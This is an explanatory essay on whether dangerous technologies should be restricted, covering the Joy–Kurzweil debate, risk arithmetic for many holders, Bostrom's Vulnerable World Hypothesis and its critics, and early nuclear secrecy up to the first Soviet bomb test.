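# Should Some Technologies Be Kept from Spreading? The Case for and against Restricting Specific Technologies

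## What the claim says and what it has to show

Governments, firms and scientific bodies sometimes keep a technology away from people who would otherwise get it. A state may refuse an export licence, a journal may ask biologists to leave a method out of a paper, and a company may let only chosen customers use its strongest AI model. Each of these is a restriction, meaning a rule or practice that withholds a technology, its inputs or the knowledge behind it. Most restrictions guard against ordinary crimes and accidents, and hardly anyone objects to requiring a licence to buy explosives, for example. The disputed claim is that certain technologies could devastate civilisation if they spread widely, so one authority or a few (a state, a group of states, an international agency, a handful of firms) should control who may have them.

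"Devastate" here refers to a species-level risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a collapse so wide that civilisation might not recover. Many writers on the subject mean something smaller, often millions of deaths. The difference matters because a policy that would be worth almost any sacrifice to prevent extinction may not be worth it to prevent a disaster that most people would survive.

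### Joy's essay and Kurzweil's reply

The modern form of the claim dates from April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He had tried out the argument six months earlier in a short talk, *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*. Joy said there that the twentieth century had an advantage with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, because making them often took large-scale work such as uranium processing, or specialised knowledge and facilities that few people had. The new technologies, he said, would be small and portable, and small groups could use them.

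The *Wired* essay named three technologies: genetics, nanotechnology (engineering matter atom by atom) and robotics. Joy thought none of them would require large facilities or rare raw materials. All three might produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered germ or a self-copying machine could keep spreading after its maker had lost interest or died.

Joy's remedy, which he called relinquishment, was to hold back technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", as quoted in a press report from the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP). His precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, and he thought verification in the new fields would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics. The precedent fits the proposal poorly because the United States gave up a class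 of weapon but carried on with microbiology, while Joy was asking for limits on the knowledge itself.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of technology, shared Joy's worry and had helped bring it to his attention, but he thought Joy's remedy went too far. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) asked how broadly society should relinquish technology. Theodore Kaczynski, the mail bomber known as the Unabomber, would have given up all modern technology. Joy would have given up only certain whole fields, but Kurzweil thought even that was untenable. He argued that nanotechnology results from a general trend towards smaller devices, which countless separate projects pursue for different ends, so there is no single programme to cancel. The same research yields both cancer treatments and pathogens. Any country that stopped would ruin itself economically. And a ban on a broad field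 would drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would have the expertise.

He offered no example of a field that had gone underground in this way, so the last point is a forecast about enforcement, though a plausible one. He did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would forgo physical devices able to replicate in a natural environment. He also wanted regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

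Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, raised a problem for both men. He wrote in MIT Technology Review that nobody can judge in advance which technologies to forgo. Engineers designed radar for war, for example, and air travel came to depend on it. This is a strong objection to giving up a whole field, but a weaker one to withholding a single well-understood item. Five years later, Joy and Kurzweil agreed on one such item. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) attacked the US government for publishing the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed about 50 million people. They argued that scientists could have published the useful findings and shared the complete sequence only with colleagues who gave security assurances.

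By then the claim had shifted from abandoning lines of research to limiting access to them. Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, a *New Scientist* interview with Joy, summed up his message as limiting access to information and technologies that could give malign individuals unprecedented power. When an authority limits access to a result instead of preventing the research, somebody still holds the result, and everyone else has to trust them. Most later proposals also limit access. A recent example is *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei rejects the relinquishment of whole areas of technology, calls Joy's worries "surprisingly prescient", and argues for chip export controls and for safeguards on what AI models will help users do.

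### The argument in four steps

Stripped of its examples, the case for restriction runs like this:

1. A capability can cause vast harm.
2. One person or a small group can use it.
3. Defence cannot keep up.
4. Restriction keeps the capability from enough people for long enough.

All four have to hold. If only large states could use the capability, for instance, the sensible response would be deterrence and treaties, and policing individuals would achieve little.

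Evidence of vast harm must include a mechanism and an estimate of scale that covers every step from design to effect. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) counts people as holders of a weapon only if they can both obtain it and deliver it in quantities that would end civilisation. Nuclear weapon designs have circulated for decades, yet by this test he finds only about two holders, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

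Evidence on how few people suffice comes from head-counts and failed attempts. Sotos searched a database of medical papers for work on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 and found about 1.56 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He treats this as a stand-in for the number of people who could exploit some future, still undescribed technique, and concedes that far fewer were engineering organisms. But the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, tried and failed to produce biological weapons even though one member had university training in virology. Amodei thinks that making such weapons has become much easier since then and that AI models could make it easier still, which is a claim about ability that experiments can test.

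The evidence on defence is a comparison of speed and cost. A contagious agent spreads by itself, while people must detect it, identify it, develop a remedy, manufacture perhaps billions of doses and distribute them before the outbreak takes hold. Sotos adds that a defence against one agent may do nothing against the next. Kurzweil's counterexample was computer viruses, which many people once expected to wreck the networks they infected. Defences developed alongside them, and he put the damage at under a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and communication links. He granted that computer viruses rarely kill, but replied that lethal threats would provoke a far more intense response. He may be right about that, but the analogy is weaker than he suggested, because engineers can restore a damaged network from backups and learn from each failure. The average loss over many small attacks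 is also a poor guide to a threat that needs to succeed only once.

The last step requires estimating who would have had the capability without the restriction, and when. Deciding how many people are "enough" and how long is "long enough" takes some arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose that N people or groups hold a capability, and that each of them, independently, has a probability p of using it catastrophically in a given year. The chance that one holder does not do so is 1 − p. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. The yearly risk is therefore

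1 − (1 − p)^N

and over y years the exponent becomes N × y. Take p to be one in ten million:

| Holders | Risk per year | Risk over ten years | Years until the risk reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one in a million | one in 100,000 | about 690,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | about 6,900 |
| 180,000 | 1.8% | 16% | about 39 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 63% | about 7 |

Sotos gives a shortcut for the last column, 0.7 divided by N × p. Only the product matters, so halving the number of holders reduces the risk as much as halving each holder's chance of acting. A restriction that cuts a million holders to 100,000 still leaves a risk of about 1% a year, or 9.5% over a decade. Delay also reduces risk: if an authority keeps the number of holders at ten for five years before a million people get the capability, the world avoids a risk of about 39%. After that, the risk is 9.5% a year, unless somebody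 has used the time to build a defence.

These figures are less solid than they look, partly because holders differ in how likely they are to act. An appendix to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) adjusts for this by counting a holder with a thousand times the reference probability as a thousand ordinary holders. If a million people hold the technique, and one has a 10% chance of acting each year while the rest have practically none, the total risk is close to that in the table's bottom row. But a rule that shuts out 999,000 of the harmless holders barely lowers the risk if it misses the dangerous one. Sotos mentions the extreme case of a person who learns the technique in order to end civilisation. That person's p is 1, so the number of other holders no longer matters. A restriction that identifies dangerous people well can therefore reduce risk more than one that only limits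 the number of holders.

Holders also don't choose independently. Amodei observes that mass murderers copy one another, with serial killing common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings in the decades after. Catastrophic attempts might likewise stay at zero for years and then come in clusters. He also suspects that the few people who could release a plague today are unusually unlikely to want to, because they tend to have doctorates, careers and a lot to lose. If so, wider access would raise the average p as well as N, and the table would understate the danger. The best objection he knows of is that biological attacks are slow, hard to aim and may infect the attacker, so most violent people may never want to attempt one. He considers that flimsy protection to rely on.

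The biggest problem is that nobody knows p. The figure of one in ten million comes from a 2013 model by Joshua Cooper, who assumed it for the sake of calculation. With a million holders, a p of one in a billion gives a risk of 0.1% a year, and a p of one in a million gives 63%. There is no record of past catastrophes to show which value is more accurate. Using an average doesn't solve the problem. If p is equally likely to be zero or two in ten million, its mean is the same as in the table, but the ten-year risk for a million holders falls from 63% to 43%. The formula also assumes that every attempt succeeds, and it leaves out whatever good the holders do with the technology. More modestly, it does show that trust in the average person is no reassurance once there are millions of holders.

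### What an authority can restrict

Restrictions can apply to five different things:

- **Knowledge**, such as a pathogen's genome or the design of a weapon.
- **Materials**, such as uranium or synthetic DNA.
- **Equipment**, such as the centrifuges that enrich uranium or the chips that run AI models.
- **The finished product**, such as a bomb or a trained AI model.
- **Use**, where people may keep the thing and the law watches or punishes what they do with it.

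Knowledge is the hardest of these to take back, because people can copy it for free and the original owner cannot tell how many copies exist. Materials and equipment are easier to count. The ideal target is a chokepoint, a scarce input or step that every user of a technology needs and that an authority can watch or withhold. Nuclear weapons have one, since a builder needs enriched uranium or plutonium and both are hard to make. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, say this bottleneck makes nuclear nonproliferation (the policy of keeping the number of holders small) at least partly enforceable, and they see no physical equivalent in AI. Engineers can sometimes build a chokepoint on purpose. Kurzweil describes a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which tiny self-copying machines would have to fetch their instructions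 from a secure central server instead of carrying them, which would give whoever ran the server control of the industry.

Most of the disputed technologies are dual use, meaning they can both help and harm, so restricting the harm also restricts the benefit. This is clear in genetics, where a laboratory that learns to correct a faulty gene also learns something about how to damage a healthy one.

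Whether wide access is dangerous overall depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more when both spend the same amount. For example, anyone can download fuzzers, programs that test other software by feeding it malformed inputs until something breaks. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzers have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems under test. A contagious pathogen probably favours attackers.

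### Three objections and four questions

Critics of restriction make three separate complaints, and a given restriction may be open to one of them and not to the others.

The first is that control is impossible. The philosopher Max More answered Joy within weeks in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He asked how anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group from pursuing the new technologies when the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear technology, which is easier to detect.

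Another objection is that control comes too late. Even Kurzweil and Joy admitted that "un-publishing" the influenza genome was like gathering horses back into the barn.

The third is that control is dangerous because those who enforce it gain power over everyone else. Max More thought that coercion would turn relinquishment from a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". Kapoor and Narayanan make a less dramatic argument, that each new digital technology brings new demands for restriction and the state's power over what people may build and publish never shrinks back. This worry leads some critics to favour decentralisation, which spreads capabilities among many independent holders so that none can dominate the rest. It leads others to focus on building defences. The worry is strongest for ambitious schemes, above all the worldwide policing that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered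 as a response to technologies that would devastate civilisation by default.

None of this can be settled in general, since uranium, software and viruses differ in just the respects that matter. Four questions make particular cases comparable:

- **What could the authority control?** A real chokepoint, or only one supply among several?
- **How long did control hold?** The clock starts when others could have had the capability and stops when they got it.
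- **What did it cost?** Money is part of the answer, along with lost research, lost trade and lost liberty.
- **Who held it?** Some person or body kept the technology or decided who could have it, and others either could or could not check what they did.

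## Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance and policing

Most restrictions work by withholding something scarce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers a technology that would let anyone cause mass destruction with ordinary household items. He concludes that, because there would be nothing scarce to withhold, every state would have to monitor people instead of materials.

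### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, wrecks the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn a black ball so far because of luck more than wise policy.

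Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. In Bostrom's version, a bomb would need only an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, with no enriched uranium or plutonium. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. He might convince the US government to close every university physics department, but the physicists it shut out would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would also discover the method on their own.

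The government could instead restrict the materials by banning glass and seizing batteries, but shards of glass would lie about for years, and no civilisation can do without metal. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, give up electricity, and live with paid informants, police raids and execution on the spot for anyone who keeps forbidden materials. The authorities cannot control the knowledge, materials or equipment, and anybody can make the finished product, so they can only restrict its use.

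### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That last phrase is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which he defines by three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
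- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many are self-interested, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold well short of extinction, reasoning that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept far more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional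 destruction of whole regions. He also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, about extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, but he doesn't rely on it.

Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by how the damage comes about:

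| Type | What goes wrong | His example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | The bomb made of glass, metal and a battery | Policing of individuals, plus a world authority to make every state do it |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use their destructive power | A nuclear first strike that the attacker survives | Governance of states |
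| 2b | A great many people each do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Governance of states, with closer policing only where the damage is hard to observe |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that even cooperating people miss | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter" | Caution by whoever goes first, and some way to hold back those who follow |

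Whether a technology creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on both how easy an attack is and how much it destroys. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear bomb. He expects that civilisation would fall within a few years if the same effort could produce a germ that kills billions from a single release.

In a Type 2a vulnerability, even governments that are not run by fanatics could have reason to start a devastating war. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war partly because each could strike back after an attack, especially from submarines that the other could not find. If inventions had made submarines easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever country fired first might have escaped almost unharmed, and each government would have known that the other had this option.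 Surveillance of citizens would not reduce this danger. Bostrom suspects that stronger domestic control could make it worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

The relevant precedent for Type 0 is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. They had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. A dozen years earlier, their colleagues had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, and that calculation happened to be right.

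### Why policing and global governance remain

Bostrom lists four ways to make a vulnerable world safe:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that nobody dangerous is left among those who have the means.
3. Build extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Build effective global governance.

Bostrom dismisses a general halt to technology, partly because he defines technology to include scientific ideas and ways of organising people as well as machines. A halt would therefore have to stop inventive activity almost everywhere, and success would itself be a catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. He does favour giving up certain lines of work, such as laser enrichment of uranium, which could let a small plant produce bomb material with less energy. He also wants governments and scientists to slow dangerous technologies relative to protective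 ones, an idea that overlaps with software developer Vitalik Buterin's programme for building defences. But a delay is useful only if a defence eventually arrives, and Bostrom thinks destruction might keep the advantage even after people have invented nearly everything they can.

Bostrom estimates that if half of the apocalyptic residual had a change of heart, Type 1 risk would fall by only perhaps 5% or 10%. His reason is that nobody knows how many such people a disaster would require. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, or ten million, or everyone alive, and he treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving a group reduces its size by only 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty covers three powers of ten, that is a tenth of the range, and if it covers six, a twentieth. Across the rest of the range, halving the group would not change the outcome, because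 there would either still be enough would-be destroyers to cause the disaster or have been too few to begin with. (If a single success is enough and the yearly risk is small, halving the group halves the yearly risk, but this only doubles the expected time until a disaster.) Motives matter more for Type 2a, because changing the attitudes of two or three governments might be enough to prevent the disaster.

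Bostrom considers ordinary restrictions only partly effective. Censorship is a stopgap, because other people rediscover what the censor hides. He calls withholding materials "a great way to mitigate some kinds of" threat, but it fails if the ingredients are already widely available. Punishment won't deter somebody who is willing to die. He arrives at policing and global governance by elimination, and thinks the two together could stabilise most vulnerabilities.

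### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what sufficient policing might look like, Bostrom describes what he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. He says the tag's Orwellian name is intentional. Software interprets the video and sound as they come in. When it detects something suspicious, it passes the feed to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both software and human overseers watch the officers.

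Bostrom says that at around $140 per person per year, the authorities could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. For 7.7 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The figure is a price at which the scheme would become affordable, not an estimate based on the prices of devices, networks and officers. He expects technology costs to fall enough to make the scheme affordable, and adds that it might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes.

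Accuracy may be a bigger obstacle than money. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which makes at least 7,700 people worldwide. If, hypothetically, all of them attempted an attack and the system stopped 99.9% of the attempts, about eight would succeed. The loss of eight cities would be terrible but would probably fall below his threshold for devastation, while eight releases of a germ that can kill billions would exceed it. For the worst weapons, the system would have to be almost perfect, even though attackers would know they were being watched.

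The surveillance system would also have to exist in advance. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining the following week how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. The authorities might have only days or hours to respond, too little time to set up worldwide surveillance. He therefore considers building the system early and leaving it mostly switched off, which he admits amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism". Once switched on, it would have to run until somebody found a defence, or permanently if no defence is possible.

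Bostrom leaves open who would be in charge. It could be a world institution, or a superpower that became dominant enough to impose the scheme on everyone else. If one person could kill billions with a germ, Bostrom would find it unacceptable for any state to opt out, even a well-run democracy whose constitution protects privacy.

Bostrom offers a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance rather than a recommendation. Such a reason counts in favour, but others may outweigh it. He says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He names several dangers: despots could protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He says he has left the full weighing of these dangers to others. The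 measures he would start with are modest, such as background checks in certain laboratories and stricter checks on the customers of biotechnology suppliers. Still, he states without qualification in his summary for policymakers that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", a claim that critics have good reason to test.

### Is there a black ball?

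The economist Robin Hanson answered an early version of the paper in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He doubted the popular belief that guns, germs, planes and computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and said he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. Lethality rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

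This is good evidence against the claim that the world is already growing steadily more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, because a single invention could break the trend. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the top US military officer of the Second World War, said, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, and everything he knew about explosives supported his prediction.

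Nielsen, a physicist, also responds to the argument that if an easy catastrophe were possible, it would have happened by accident long ago. He replies that only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have occurred by chance, but people who understand a subject know where to look. He imagines a planet with magnesium sand and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Ordinary fires go out at once there, so its inhabitants don't know that fire is dangerous until their chemists learn how to light the sand, which then burns across the planet. The opposite view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that the capability to cause catastrophe easily is extremely unlikely to appear, even under today's weak policing. Nobody can test in advance whether the world is friendly or vulnerable, so the probability on which Bostrom's argument depends remains a judgement.

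Other critics argue that many violent groups want something governments can bargain over, and that people who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer and probably less capable. Bostrom replies that in a large enough population somebody will do almost anything, whether from hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity, and that the first attack would give many more people the idea. He also points out that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Whether the rarity of such people protects civilisation depends on the weapon. It might with the bomb of glass and metal, because hundreds of people would each have to destroy a city to devastate civilisation, but a handful of people would be enough with a self-spreading germ.

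### Is invention a blind draw?

In Bostrom's urn, no one knows a ball's colour until it is drawn. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that real inventions rarely come as such a surprise, because engineers develop a technology through many steps of testing and improvement, and usually build on existing ones. He proposes mapping the connections between technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that researchers can spot the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to repairing a car, whose thousands of parts may seem hopeless to the owner, while a mechanic who knows how groups of parts work together will find the fault without replacing them all. Forecasters already have some tools for making such a map, including expert surveys and patent analysis.

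Bostrom partly agrees, suggesting that the balls might have textures that hint at their colours. His advice against laser enrichment assumes that they do. But the hints are less reliable when research is further from its eventual use. Nobody could have marked early quantum mechanics as a step towards nuclear war, for example. A good map would also show attackers where to look. Nielsen worries that naming a "recipe for ruin" may be almost enough to bring it about, and Bostrom concedes that risk assessment can produce dangerous information. Somebody would have to keep parts of the map secret, which is the problem Szilard faced in the thought experiment.

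In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok draws the opposite lesson from the urn. He argues that if each dangerous technology has an antidote among the other balls, people should draw faster and draw several at once. Vaccines and better protective equipment, for example, could counter an engineered germ without any surveillance. Drawing several balls together raises the chance that the antidote comes out no later than the poison, and drawing faster shortens the gap between them. If a weapon would arrive in ten years and its antidote in twenty, doubling the pace of all research would bring the weapon in five years and the antidote in ten, so the world would be exposed for five years instead of ten.

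In the extreme case, Tabarrok puts only two balls in the urn, one fatal and one its antidote. A society that draws neither survives for a finite number of centuries until a natural catastrophe destroys it. A society that draws both has, in the worst case, a 50% chance of dying at once and a 50% chance of lasting indefinitely. If each century of survival counts as one unit, drawing has an expected value of half a unit per century without end, which eventually exceeds any finite total. The arithmetic is correct, but following it means accepting up to a 50% chance of killing everyone for the sake of people who might live thousands of centuries from now. Many readers will take that as a reason to distrust this way of counting.

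The assumption that antidotes exist is the weaker part of the argument. Tabarrok argues that white balls are so common, with at most about one black ball in 500 million, that each black ball could almost certainly have its own antidote. But this only shows that there are enough white balls to assign one to each black ball. Whether any of them neutralises a particular weapon depends on physics or biology, not on how many there are. Faster research also doesn't speed up the manufacture and delivery of a vaccine.

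He is more persuasive about the errors of regulators. If they cannot tell black balls from white, they will hold back some of the technologies that could protect us from the black ones. The people who obey a ban may be the ones who least need it. He says that General Electric and Hitachi would comply with a ban on laser enrichment but North Korea would not. This argument is weaker when the laggards depend on research that the leaders publish, because a ban on the leaders then slows everyone.

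### The danger of lasting tyranny

Tabarrok also argues that a world state would itself be the kind of disaster it is supposed to prevent. States have come closest to the 15% threshold so far. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of humanity, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly a fifth of their own country's people. A global surveillance state would have to stay in power for centuries to do its job, which would give it a lasting motive to crush dissent and to stifle economic growth, since newly rich groups demand a share of power. It would want the most destructive weapons for itself, and might search the urn for black balls. Its police would depend on an AI that receives video and sound from everyone on Earth and can send armed officers after anyone, and Tabarrok considers this AI an enormous risk in itself.

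Tabarrok grants that a world state would nominally end wars between states, which account for some of those deaths, but notes that civil wars have been among the deadliest conflicts in history. Bostrom partly concedes the point in a note, saying that regimes that harm their own populations could together produce a Type 2a disaster. Tabarrok also doubts that a world state would use its power well. Many governments could tax pollution today but subsidise cars and fossil fuels instead. Bostrom writes that effective global governance makes the solution to a dangerous arms race "trivial", because it can forbid one. Tabarrok is right that having the power to forbid an arms race doesn't show that such a body would choose to do so.

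Ćirković adds that repression may create the people the surveillance is meant to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade. The mechanism is believable, but a fictional example isn't evidence of how common it is, and Ćirković gives no count of real cases. Bostrom's reasoning about powers of ten also implies that even doubling the apocalyptic residual would raise the Type 1 risk only slightly. Ćirković accepts that something like the High-tech Panopticon could be necessary in an unlucky enough world.

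The best-known estimate of the danger comes from the economist Bryan Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He feared that exaggerated talk of doomsday would become the excuse for world government, and that unification might be a greater threat than whatever it was meant to prevent. Caplan presented the 5% as a guess and added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. The figure covers the overall risk, so it doesn't show how much a surveillance scheme would add.

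A totalitarian world government might last longer than past totalitarian regimes. In an earlier summary on Econlib (2005), Caplan observed that the main ones did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. China turned towards markets after Mao. But those regimes had foreign rivals, whose success their citizens and officials could see. A world government would have no such rivals and far better surveillance than Stalin had.

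Bostrom offers three replies to the objection that such a system could lead to tyranny. First, building it carefully in calm times might lower that risk, because it could keep frightened governments from rushing through a reckless version in a crisis. Second, designers could require several independent parties to give permission before the system operates, and could have it reveal only the information that each decision needs. Third, even if some extra risk of tyranny remained, it might be worth accepting. The first reply is doubtful, since a panicked government might take over the careful project and remove its safeguards. Bostrom himself quotes a warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands.

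### Weighing the two risks

Both sides, then, are comparing one low-probability disaster with another. Control pays only if

(fall in catastrophe risk) × (badness of the catastrophe) > (added risk of irreversible tyranny) × (badness of the tyranny)

The numbers in this comparison are invented for illustration. Suppose that if an easy-to-make weapon of mass destruction appears this century, the chance of devastation is 90% without worldwide surveillance and 30% with it, a fall of 60 percentage points. Surveillance then lowers the overall risk by 12 points if the weapon has a 20% chance of appearing, but by only 3 points if that chance is 5%. It adds a risk of tyranny whether or not the weapon ever appears. The comparison sets the badness of the catastrophe at 1.

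| Chance of the weapon | Fall in catastrophe risk | Added risk of tyranny | Badness of tyranny | Weighted cost | Does control pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 points | 4 points | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 20% | 12 points | 4 points | 5 | 20 | No |
| 5% | 3 points | 4 points | 1 | 4 | No |
| 5% | 3 points | 1 point | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The first two rows differ in how bad tyranny is assumed to be. A disaster that kills 15% of humanity leaves survivors who can rebuild, so a tyranny that never ends might be several times worse. If the weapon threatened extinction instead, tyranny could be the lesser evil, and a much larger risk of it would be acceptable. Bostrom's low threshold therefore makes his hypothesis more likely to be true but his drastic remedy harder to justify.

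If Tabarrok is right that a world state would seek out destructive weapons, the fall in catastrophe risk in the second column would be smaller and could even become a rise. The last row shows the value of good safeguards, if anybody could build them. Nobody can estimate any of these inputs to within a factor of five, and an error that large is enough to reverse the answer. Hanson had roughly this problem in mind when he applied the lawyers' saying that bad cases make bad law. It is very hard to weigh an extreme and unlikely scenario that calls for more government against an equally extreme one that calls for less.

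The table also compares worldwide surveillance only with doing nothing, which makes surveillance look better than it would beside milder measures. Suppose that narrow restrictions on a few dangerous technologies could cut the risk of catastrophe by 8 of the 12 points, with hardly any risk of tyranny. Surveillance would then cut it by only 4 more points while adding 4 points of tyranny risk, so it would not be worthwhile if tyranny were even slightly worse than the catastrophe. Tabarrok accepts that moderate policing of particular technologies could do some good, and cites the agreements and monitoring that have restrained nuclear weapons. Bostrom would also start with narrow measures, though he warns that they cover only some scenarios and may not last. How much they can achieve depends on whether the dangerous technologies have chokepoints, and Bostrom designed his imaginary bomb to have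 none.

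## Nuclear weapons: from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A real nuclear bomb, unlike the one in Bostrom's thought experiment, has a chokepoint in its fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes. Governments first tried to keep the science secret rather than control the material, then discussed putting the nuclear industry under international ownership, and only in the 1960s settled on a treaty with inspectors.

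### Secrecy

Leo Szilard, the physicist in Bostrom's story, really did try to stop his colleagues from publishing. In early 1939, weeks after chemists in Berlin reported that they had split the uranium atom, he asked other physicists to withhold any results relevant to a chain reaction. The plan failed because one group, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, published anyway. In March it reported that a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which could split more atoms, and in April it estimated how many neutrons are released. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, who had similar results in New York, then published too.

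A second attempt to keep fission research secret went better. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which held back the sensitive ones. At Szilard's urging, Fermi also agreed not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a discouraging result with graphite and relied on heavy water, which was very hard to obtain, though historians disagree about how much this set them back. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin.

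The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated any information about making atomic weapons or fissile material as "restricted data" from the moment it existed, whether or not the government had produced it. Lawyers call this "born secret". The Act also stopped the United States from sharing this information with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, but Britain still tested its own bomb in 1952.

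The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American wartime project, had thought it might take the Soviets as long as twenty years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but the historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet programme only a year or two. A shortage of uranium was a more serious obstacle than American secrecy, and even perfect secrecy would probably have delayed the test only until 1951 or 1952.

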